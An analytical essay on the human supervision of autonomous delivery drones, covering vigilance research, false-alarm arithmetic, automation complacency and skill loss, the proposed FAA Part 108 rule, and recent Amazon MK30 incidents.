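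These students were distracted 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment on a very similar simulator. Most were not prone to boredom, and they earned $400 for taking part. Distraction therefore depends heavily on the operator, so neither percentage should be treated as typical of drone supervisors.

Two other experiments kept people busier. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated aircraft for two hours, with about two events a minute. In the harder task, software marked tanks in a photograph as enemies and the student approved or rejected each recommendation. The software was right 87% of the time for half the students and 60% for the others. With the less reliable software, accuracy held steady for about 45 minutes, fell for the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students could see the aircraft nearing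 the end of their routes, so they probably made a final effort. The recovery suggests that they had lost motivation at least as much as ability.

Wohleber et al. expected tired students to accept the software's recommendations more often. On the tank task, the students accepted fewer as time went on, perhaps because they had begun to avoid even checking them. This is weak evidence against complacency in drone supervisors, because complacency usually develops after software has been reliable for a long time, and even the better software in this experiment was wrong about one time in eight.

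Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, had 22 US soldiers watch a map for threats and changes in two two-hour sessions, a quiet one with 4 events a minute and a busy one with 19. Accuracy in the quiet session was 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15, and about 80% after that. In the busy session it averaged 91%. The fall in the quiet session only just reached statistical significance, and there was no significant effect when both sessions were analysed together. The pattern is consistent with the idea that too little work reduces accuracy, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

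### Alerts and the problem of belief

A drone company can use alarms so that its supervisors don't have to stare at a screen. A loud alarm largely solves the problem of noticing faults, but only those that its designers anticipated. The supervisor also has to decide whether to believe the alarm.

Suppose the alarm catches every serious anomaly, which still occurs once per 10,000 flight hours, but also goes off falsely once per 100 flight hours. The chance that an alert is real is the rate of real alerts divided by the rate of all alerts:

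$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/10{,}000 + 1/100} = \frac{1}{101}$$

The supervisor of 20 aircraft hears a false alert about every five hours. If each takes three minutes to check, false alerts add little work, occupying only 1% of the supervisor's time. But the supervisor will hear about 100 of them in the 500 hours between real anomalies, so someone who assumed every alert was false would be right 99% of the time.

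Making the aircraft safer would make the alarm harder to trust. If better engineering cut serious anomalies to one per 100,000 flight hours and false alerts stayed as common, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. For half of all alerts to be real at the original anomaly rate, false alerts would have to become 100 times rarer. Designers could reduce false alerts by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm would then miss some real faults, as a person with a higher threshold would.

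Even after a supervisor checks alerts against the drone's other readings, most of the alerts that seem confirmed can still be false. Suppose those readings look abnormal in 90% of real faults and 5% of false alerts. Out of 1,010 alerts, 10 are real and 1,000 are false. The readings would look abnormal for 9 of the real alerts and 50 of the false ones, so an alert with abnormal readings has only a 15% chance of being real.

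However, the supervisor doesn't need to believe an alert to act on it. If ignoring a real fault is more than 100 times as bad as landing a healthy drone, the supervisor should land the drone at every alert, without checking. Ignoring a fault may well be that much worse when drones fly over people. But the software could then give the landing command itself, and faster. A supervisor helps only by telling real alerts from false ones better than the software does, or by choosing a better response to the real ones.

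No experiment described here measured how well drone supervisors do this after months of false alerts. The search studies give a rough idea, since Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets when the rate was 1%, almost exactly the same as one real alert in 101. Supervisors also learn after each false alert that nothing was wrong, and that kind of feedback seems to make people more reluctant. But a supervisor has only one alert to think about every few hours, and can consult more than a single picture. Network-security analysts may be a closer comparison, because they investigate alerts one by one and most of the alerts are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

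Alerts can also overwhelm people when many arrive at once. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) describes the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion there were 275 active alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, and the system classed 87% of them as high priority. An industry guideline recommends giving that label to 5% of alarms. A storm over a drone fleet could trigger a similar flood of alerts, and the supervisor would have no way of knowing which drone to help first.

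### Do laboratory vigils exaggerate the decline?

Critics have argued since at least the 1980s that these experiments are a poor guide to real work. Wohleber et al. summarise the main objections. People who monitor systems for a living often get breaks, and the psychologist Peter Hancock blames the decline on laboratory displays that bore people and leave them with no control. Klein and Feltmate add that some researchers deliberately made their tasks less realistic to get enough false alarms for their statistics.

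Some of the evidence supports the critics. The usual decline in vigilance happens mostly in the first 20 to 30 minutes, but in the tank task it took about 45 minutes to begin. Wohleber et al. also cite two related studies with simulated drones. People got worse at detecting threats over about half an hour in the first study, but not in the second, where they could destroy the threats they detected.

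Joel Warm, a leading vigilance researcher, replied that good displays can't fully solve the problem because automation still turns operators into monitors. Laboratory studies may also underestimate the problem, because the soldiers saw four events a minute and knew the session would soon end, whereas the supervisor in the example waits 500 hours for an anomaly.

Records from working operators do show failures of attention. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 US military drone accidents, which found that inattention was one of the main contributors. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that lapses appear consistently in incident and accident records, including reduced alertness when traffic is low. Accident records can't show how common inattention is, because they leave out the shifts in which it did no harm. Mackworth's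 half hour shouldn't be treated as a rule for drone supervisors, but it would be a bigger mistake to assume that they are immune.

### Breaks, rotation and added tasks

Breaks have the best support. Mackworth's results favor them, and Klein and Feltmate describe a clock experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A supervisor who did this alone would leave the fleet unwatched about a tenth of the time, so a second person has to cover the desk during breaks.

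Rotating supervisors would provide that cover. Kelley and colleagues suggest switching tasks at set intervals, since accuracy had dropped within 30 minutes, but they did not test the idea. Handing over every half hour would also mean that each new supervisor starts without knowing what the fleet is doing. The best interval for drone supervisors is unknown and probably depends on how long they take to learn the fleet's state.

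The evidence for added tasks is mixed. Kelley and colleagues gave some soldiers a second task, keeping a drone's camera on a target, and exposed others to bright light. Neither clearly helped, but two of the three groups had only five people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The study in which people could destroy the threats they found suggests that an added task should follow from what the supervisor notices. Unrelated work may just distract supervisors further.

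Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people got feedback increased detection. A drone company could create such bursts by inserting simulated faults, called seeded anomalies, into supervisors' work. The bursts also increased false alarms, so supervisors would land more healthy drones unnecessarily.

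## Trust in reliable automation and the loss of skill

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to know what to do about it. Reliable software gives the supervisor little chance to learn this, because it handles almost every problem itself. Its reliability also gives the supervisor a good reason to stop checking it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, with the easy ones removed. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored the automatic controls and took over when these failed.

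Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people best remember what they use often. Yet when the automation hands over control, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than the old manual job required.

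Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person who has to act within seconds cannot do that. The automation may also have hidden the problem by correcting for it. On a drone with eight rotors, for instance, software might compensate for a weakening motor so well that the flight looks normal until the other motors reach their limits.

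Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, yet they ask the operator to monitor those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Losing manual flying skill matters less with drones. It hardly matters for Wing's pilots, who have no joystick. They do need to diagnose faults and choose responses, and they may go weeks without doing either.

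### Constant and variable reliability

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether automation with constant reliability makes people worse at catching its failures. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Its reliability stayed constant for some and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer failures than those with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

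The result for monitoring alone suggests that people could still recognise a failure, and missed failures because they had moved their attention to the other tasks. Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

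People in the experiment performed well when they had nothing else to do, but this is weak evidence about drone supervisors, even though monitoring is most of their job. Supervisors also follow the weather, crewed traffic and messages from ground staff, and they have to divide their attention among many drones. The people in the experiment also met failures within minutes, while a supervisor might wait 500 hours for one.

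People kept checking the automation when its reliability varied, but nobody would want to make a drone less consistent just to keep its supervisors checking. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### When checking less is reasonable

Whether these people made a mistake depends on how often they should have checked. Suppose a supervisor looks over the whole fleet every *τ* minutes, and faults that set off no alarm arrive at a rate of *λ* per minute. Each check costs *c* in effort, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed costs *k*. On average, a fault appears halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for *τ*/2 minutes. The total cost per minute is therefore

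$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda k \tau}{2}$$

and it is lowest when

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

Suppose such a fault occurs once in 500 hours (30,000 minutes) on watch, and each minute of delay in noticing it is as bad as the effort of 600 checks. The supervisor should then check every 10 minutes. If the software becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to 100 minutes. The average fault then goes unnoticed for 50 minutes instead of five, but the total harm from delays falls to a tenth because faults are so much rarer.

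It is therefore rational for supervisors to check less as software improves, up to a point. Complacency means checking less than is rational, so one missed failure doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent. The participants in the 1993 experiment may have been sensible to concentrate on the tasks that certainly needed them.

However, a supervisor who finds a fault after 50 minutes cannot help a drone whose battery lasts only five minutes. Oversight can become nominal even when nobody has made an error, which matters for deciding whether to blame the supervisor but does not prevent the crash.

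Supervisors also lack the experience to judge the right interval for themselves. With the fleet of 20 aircraft in the earlier example, one supervisor in eight would see no serious anomaly in six months. In a fleet 100 times safer, 98% would see none. A supervisor who has seen none in six months can't tell which of these fleets they are watching, and a software update may suddenly change how safe the fleet is. The company has records from every flight and could tell its supervisors which faults are still common.

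It could also set the interval itself. This may be necessary because the supervisor has to do the checking, while other people suffer most of the harm from a crash. But a compulsory check is easy to do badly. Plants used to make operators log their readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

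If people check automation less as it improves, its rare failures may do more damage. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

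For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation, although the results varied between studies.

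The trade-off was much stronger, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90, in studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An autonomous drone goes beyond this point, since it also carries out the actions it chooses. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, and most of the 18 studies used students as participants.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found no support for it, and on their measure, awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant would not close while the computer system that guided the operators kept working. They also object that the study may have had too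 few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The nuclear study and the meta-analysis may both be right, but about different drone emergencies. If a motor stops and the software reports it correctly, the situation resembles the nuclear study, and more automation could well help the supervisor. The meta-analysis is probably the better guide when the software misjudges the situation, because the supervisor then loses its help just when they need it. A supervisor is most valuable in those cases, so the nuclear result is only modestly reassuring.

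### The skills that airline pilots keep

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and they still have to fly without it occasionally. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, beside a co-pilot who carried out instructions but had orders not to point out problems.

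The pilots' hand-eye skills (reading the instruments and moving the controls) were rusty but mostly intact, although only 2 of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all the automation off. This agrees with a 1971 study, cited by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

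The 747 pilots also had trouble with these cognitive skills. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the old navigation equipment, so their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

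Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, and made three instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the working ones in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude.

In the hardest test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Half of the pilots then set off the warning four or more times, and one set it off 13 times. Nearly all of them eventually worked out the cause. Understanding the problem therefore took much more effort than noticing it, even for pilots with thousands of flight hours.

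Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually think about other things while the automation flies may lose the ability to sort out abnormal events. If so, paying attention during routine flights would help pilots keep that ability. But the correlation comes from only 16 pilots, and some may be less attentive in general. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study shows more clearly which skills were weak than how much they had declined.

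Drone supervisors rely almost entirely on the skills that fade: recognising an abnormal situation, remembering the procedure and knowing what should happen next. The handling skills that last don't help them, because they don't have the controls those skills are for.

### Air France 447

A failure much like the one in the hardest test led to the crash of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recovered it, and it hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

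The probes were working again within about a minute. The pilots had noticed the problem at once, and they had full authority over an aircraft that responded to its controls. They also had more time than an operator would have in most drone emergencies. But they did not understand what was happening, so they never gave the command that would have helped, which was to lower the nose and keep it down.

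The stall warning made this harder. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose. The right action therefore seemed to set off the alarm. A crew that understood stalls well might have worked out what was happening, but that was a lot to expect of people who had been supervising an autopilot in the middle of the night.

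Air France 447 is only partly a case of pilots forgetting how to fly, though it is often cited as one. The French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude, so they could hardly have lost those skills. In the simulator, by contrast, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although half of them struggled afterwards.

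### Endoscopists after three months with AI

More recent evidence on what happens when people get used to a machine's help comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

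The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients, compared with 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune.

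But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

The examinations done with AI are a reason to suspect something of this kind. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also lower than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The gap could be due to chance. But many trials report that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, and if it does, a lower rate with AI suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that those trials exaggerated the benefit because regular use of AI had made the doctors in them worse without it.

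Three months is also a very short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. Such a change would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and the effect might disappear quickly if the AI stayed off.

Other doctors disagree about how worried to be. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* regards a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and that this becomes unsafe only if their employer fails to preserve the skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous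 trials. The Polish result is a good reason to measure how well drone supervisors perform unaided, but it is weak evidence of how fast their performance would decline.

### Five supervised hours

People can only lose a skill they once had. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their reassuring result about hand-eye skills may not hold for pilots who receive less basic training. Drone companies may already rely on supervisors who never had the skills to lose. James McDanolds had flown single aircraft before supervising ten, but a new supervisor at Zipline can learn the job in about two weeks and may never see an aircraft fail.

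The proposed US rule, Part 108, would require a flight coordinator to have five hours of supervised experience on the model of aircraft, and then five hours a year to stay current. A flight coordinator watches the flights and intervenes, but needs no pilot certificate. Five hours may be enough to learn the display and the routine of an ordinary shift, but it is far too short to learn about rare failures from experience. The table assumes one serious anomaly per 10,000 flight hours, as before.

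| Aircraft supervised | Chance of seeing a serious anomaly in five hours | Hours on watch for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 30,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 5% | 300 |

With 20 aircraft, 99 out of 100 new coordinators would qualify without having seen a serious anomaly. Those who had seen one would have learned about only one kind of failure. If there were ten equally common kinds, each would occur once every 5,000 hours on watch, or about 125 working weeks. An instructor could describe the others, but Bainbridge doubted that people remember much classroom teaching without practical exercises.

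The annual requirement is also weak, because a full-time supervisor meets it on the first day of work each year without handling an abnormal flight. It would therefore affect only people who rarely work at the desk, and some of them could still go for many months without practice. The pilots in the 1971 study had lost much of their cognitive skill after four months. Existing US rules are stricter for cognitively demanding flying. Casner and colleagues note that pilots who fly by instruments may go only six months without practice, compared with almost two years for simple flights without passengers.

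The number of abnormal situations a supervisor of autonomous aircraft has handled would be a better measure of experience than hours. Counting hours made more sense for people who fly by hand, because they practise the relevant skills on every flight.

### Simulators and periodic manual work

A simulator can provide those situations quickly. A trainee given a fault every ten minutes would face 30 in five hours. Seeing 30 faults on a real desk with 20 aircraft would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that armies have the same problem with tasks that a soldier may never perform for real but must still be ready for.

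Drone companies can simulate a supervisor's job more easily than airlines can simulate a pilot's, because the supervisor works at a pair of screens, while an airliner simulator has to reproduce a moving cockpit. The Oregon State trials recreated the supervisor's workstation well enough to test pilots with 96 drones in the air. Companies could probably give every supervisor regular practice on the interface they use at work.

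Deciding what to practise is difficult because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and the faults that software leaves unresolved are likely to be ones its designers did not foresee. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Casner and colleagues found some support for this. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better in the three tests, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

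A supervisor could therefore practise choosing where to land with incomplete information, or deciding which of two instruments to trust, under conditions that change each time. This should help supervisors understand a problem and choose a response. It would probably help them less with noticing a problem, because a trainee in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong.

Periodic manual work doesn't have that limitation, because it takes place during ordinary operations. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to spend scheduled time working with the AI off. A drone supervisor could spend a few minutes making the software's decisions rather than hand-flying, which would be pointless practice for someone who will never do it in an emergency. The supervisor might decide where each drone should land if it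 had to come down now, or whether the wind still allows launches. The software would keep flying the aircraft and show its own choice afterwards, so the supervisor's mistakes would put nobody at risk.

The order matters because a supervisor who saw the software's choice first would only have to approve it, much as an airline pilot steering by hand can simply follow computed commands. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand in this way is probably not enough to keep a pilot's skills sharp. No trial has tested this exercise with drone supervisors, but it would at least give them regular feedback on their judgement, which an uneventful shift does not.

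Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. That investment looks affordable for a drone fleet. At Zipline's advertised wage of $45 to $48 an hour, one hour of practice a week would cost about six cents per flight hour if the supervisor had 20 aircraft in the air for the other 39 working hours. Simulators and instructors would add to the cost, but the cost per flight falls as each supervisor oversees more aircraft, so the companies with the most aircraft per supervisor can best afford the training.

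## What the supervisor is able to change

Training can teach a supervisor which command to give, but the command also has to improve the outcome. A supervisor who makes no mistakes can still fail to improve it, because the right command may not exist, may not reach the aircraft, or may duplicate what the software has already done.

### The commands on the screen

A fleet supervisor usually has a short menu of commands. Each one sets a goal and leaves the flying to the software.

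| Command | When it helps | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (hover or circle) | The supervisor needs time to find out more | It uses battery power and may keep the drone close to the hazard |
| Return | The weather ahead is bad | A drone with a failing motor flies all the way back over houses |
| Land now | A motor is failing or the battery is almost empty | The nearest ground may be a road |
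| Divert to another site | A headwind has put home out of reach | The other site may be occupied |
| Pause the fleet's launches | A hazard threatens drones that have not left yet | Deliveries are late, and drones already in the air get no help |

Companies usually don't let supervisors steer the aircraft directly. A Wing pilot who learned that a drone was about to come down in a garden pond couldn't move it two metres to the left. Steering would require live video and a fast radio link. It would also take all of the supervisor's attention, leaving the other aircraft unwatched.

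The menu works well when the software has assessed the situation correctly and only needs a new goal, but it works badly when that assessment is wrong, because the same software carries out the command. If an altitude sensor reads 30 feet too high, a drone that receives "land now" may hit the ground before it has slowed down. Amazon lost two MK30 delivery drones in testing in December 2024 because of incorrect altitude readings, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A landing command would presumably have relied on the same readings.

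### Simplified user interaction

The proposed US rule, Part 108, would legally require this kind of menu, which it calls "simplified user interaction". Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than control the aircraft directly, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). This would be a large change from the FAA's current rules for small drones, which let a person without a pilot certificate fly one only if the supervising pilot can "immediately take direct control".

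In exchange, the aircraft would have to survive more problems by itself. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* lists some of the proposed design requirements. For example, losing power from one part of the propulsion system should not bring the drone down, and the drone must be able to identify and avoid conditions it was not built for.

The proposal divides the authority that a remote pilot in command now holds. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's aircraft but would not normally interact with them. The flight coordinator, working at the screen, would be able to command the aircraft and would have "tactical oversight". The manufacturer would publish the ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its manual, so neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would decide how many aircraft each coordinator may handle.

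Many commenters on the proposal wanted to keep a manual override. *Part 108* (2025), by the training company Drone U, argues that removing it would bring "brittleness and higher crash risk". *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let's Make Sure It Works For Everyone* (2025), by the drone maker DJI, objects that the rule would exclude most drones now in use, including docked ones that fly largely by themselves but let a pilot take over. Neither company is neutral, since DJI sells such drones and Drone U trains pilots to fly them, but the delivery companies that would benefit from the rule are not neutral either.

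The objectors' best evidence is experience. Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA that most flights beyond visual line of sight already combine automation with human control, and that thousands of waivers have proved this safe. That record deserves some weight, but most of those flights had one pilot for each drone, so they are poor evidence about a supervisor who suddenly takes the controls of one drone out of fifty. A safe record also can't show how many flights needed the pilot.

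A manual override, however, gives a person control of an unfamiliar situation that they are poorly prepared to handle. The supervisor has not been flying the aircraft and may never have learned how, and the position on the screen may be several seconds old. Even experienced 747 pilots mostly followed a false airspeed reading, and the MIT participants who kept intervening made their software perform worse.

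A person's command can also conflict with an automatic response that was working. In 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The airliner's collision-avoidance system had instructed its crew to climb, but they obeyed a controller who told them to descend. The cargo jet's crew were also descending, as their own system had instructed. The airliner's descent might have been safe if the cargo jet had not also been descending, but the controller did not know what the two systems had instructed.

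Whether an override helps therefore depends mostly on what the person knows that the aircraft doesn't. A pilot inspecting a bridge can look up and see a cable that the drone has missed. A delivery supervisor miles away usually sees only data from the drone and the traffic feeds, and has little basis for overruling them. For this reason, DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) offers a reasonable compromise in its counter-proposal, which would leave the FAA's rule largely as it is for automated fleets and add a separate track for low-risk flights with a certificated pilot in the loop throughout. Ryan reports that the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule.

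### When the link drops

The supervisor can't change a drone's plan while the radio or mobile-phone link to it is down. If the link stays down for longer than a set time, the drone follows a plan that it stored before the loss, which might be to continue to its destination, circle, fly home or land. In the meantime, the supervisor can warn air traffic control and keep other drones out of the way.

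The link may be less reliable in an emergency than in ordinary flight. An electrical fault can disable both a motor and the radio, and a drone that is coming down may drop behind a building that blocks the signal. A link that works for 99.9% of all flight time could therefore still fail in one serious emergency out of five. If it does, the supervisor can't succeed in more than 80% of those emergencies, however skilled they are.

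An outage can also disconnect the whole fleet. Fifty drones might each have a sensible plan to fly home, but they will have to queue if they all arrive together at a site with ten landing pads. If each pad can take one drone a minute, the last ten wait about four minutes while their batteries drain. The supervisor cannot set the landing order without a link, so the engineers must plan for this beforehand. During the outage, those engineers have more control over the aircraft than the supervisor who is formally in charge.

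### When the aircraft acts first

Collision avoidance has to be automatic when a supervisor would react too slowly to prevent the collision. The supervisor can then only support a swerve that has already begun, interfere with it or leave it alone.

Automatic avoidance can also cause an accident before anyone can stop it. The Adam Report (2025) describes a test in which an Amazon MK30 hovered over a delivery spot where testers had deliberately placed a cart. An employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected that drone and descended, which would have been correct if the air below had been clear, but it struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then rose again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed.

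The NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the accident to the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but its findings also list "Aircraft control - Pilot". A remote supervisor could hardly have prevented the first impact, because MK30s drop their packages from about 13 feet and a descent from that height takes a few seconds at most.

Sometimes the software has not detected a hazard and the supervisor is unaware of it too. Some aircraft do not broadcast their position, and the proposed rule would require drones to detect them only in certain places, mainly the most densely populated areas and the controlled airspace around busier airports. In much of the remaining low airspace, a crewed aircraft without a transmitter would have to give way to the drone.

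AOPA (2025), an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, objects that these pilots will rarely see a drone in time. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that put the chance of seeing a hobbyist-sized drone at well under 10%. AOPA has an interest in sparing its members the cost of new equipment, but its objection is strong. A crop-spraying plane and a delivery drone could converge without either detecting the other. A supervisor whose traffic display relies on the same broadcasts would not see the plane either, so giving them a joystick would make no difference.

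### Measuring the supervisor's contribution

The supervisor's contribution to safety is the risk of losing an aircraft without the supervisor, minus the risk with one:

$$C = R_{\text{without}} - R_{\text{with}}$$

A supervisor's command contributes almost nothing if the software would have done the same thing anyway. FLYING reports that an MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable in November 2025 as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. The drone then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which it switches to vertical flight and uses its own sensors to find a clear spot. A supervisor who pressed "land" at that moment would have added nothing, although a log might record a successful intervention.

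The supervisor's contribution should therefore be measured against the best automatic response that the company could reasonably have installed. Suppose a drone keeps flying until its battery is empty unless someone intervenes. A supervisor who lands it saves it every time, but if engineers could easily have made it land by itself, most of that contribution comes from their choice not to.

The contribution can also be negative, because a supervisor sometimes interrupts a flight that would have ended safely. Let *u* be the rate of emergencies in which the software would lose the aircraft, and *s* the share of these that the supervisor saves. Let *v* be the rate at which the supervisor intervenes in healthy flights, and *h* the chance that such an intervention causes a loss. Then

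$$C = us - vh$$

This example uses the invented figures from earlier sections. The software leaves one emergency unresolved per 10,000 flight hours, the supervisor saves 51% of those aircraft, and there is one false alert per 100 flight hours. The example also assumes that the supervisor lands the drone at every alert, and that one in 1,000 unplanned landings of a healthy drone ends in a loss. The second row of the table shows the same supervisor with software that is ten times better.

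| Emergencies per million flight hours | Losses prevented | Losses caused | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 10 | +41 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 10 | −4.9 |

The better software cuts the fleet's losses from 59 aircraft per million flight hours to about 15, but the fleet would lose only 10 if the supervisor did nothing. When emergencies are rarer than about one per 51,000 flight hours, the supervisor's interventions lose more aircraft than they save. The fleet has crossed that point because emergencies have become rarer while false alerts have not, and the supervisor is no worse at the job than before.

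Companies don't have to remove the supervisor once the software is good enough. The supervisor could ignore the least reliable alerts, or respond with a hold instead of a landing. But a company that never estimates *v* and *h* can't know whether its supervisor is helping. A company could replay each real intervention in a simulator without the supervisor's command and see whether the drone would have survived. The answer would depend on the quality of the simulator, and the method would miss emergencies in which the supervisor should have acted but didn't.

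### Two strikes on one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30s flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but both drones sustained substantial damage and a battery caught fire. The times below come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's factual narrative of the first strike and has a record of the second.

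| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 200 feet |
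| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, roughly 160 feet east of the crane |

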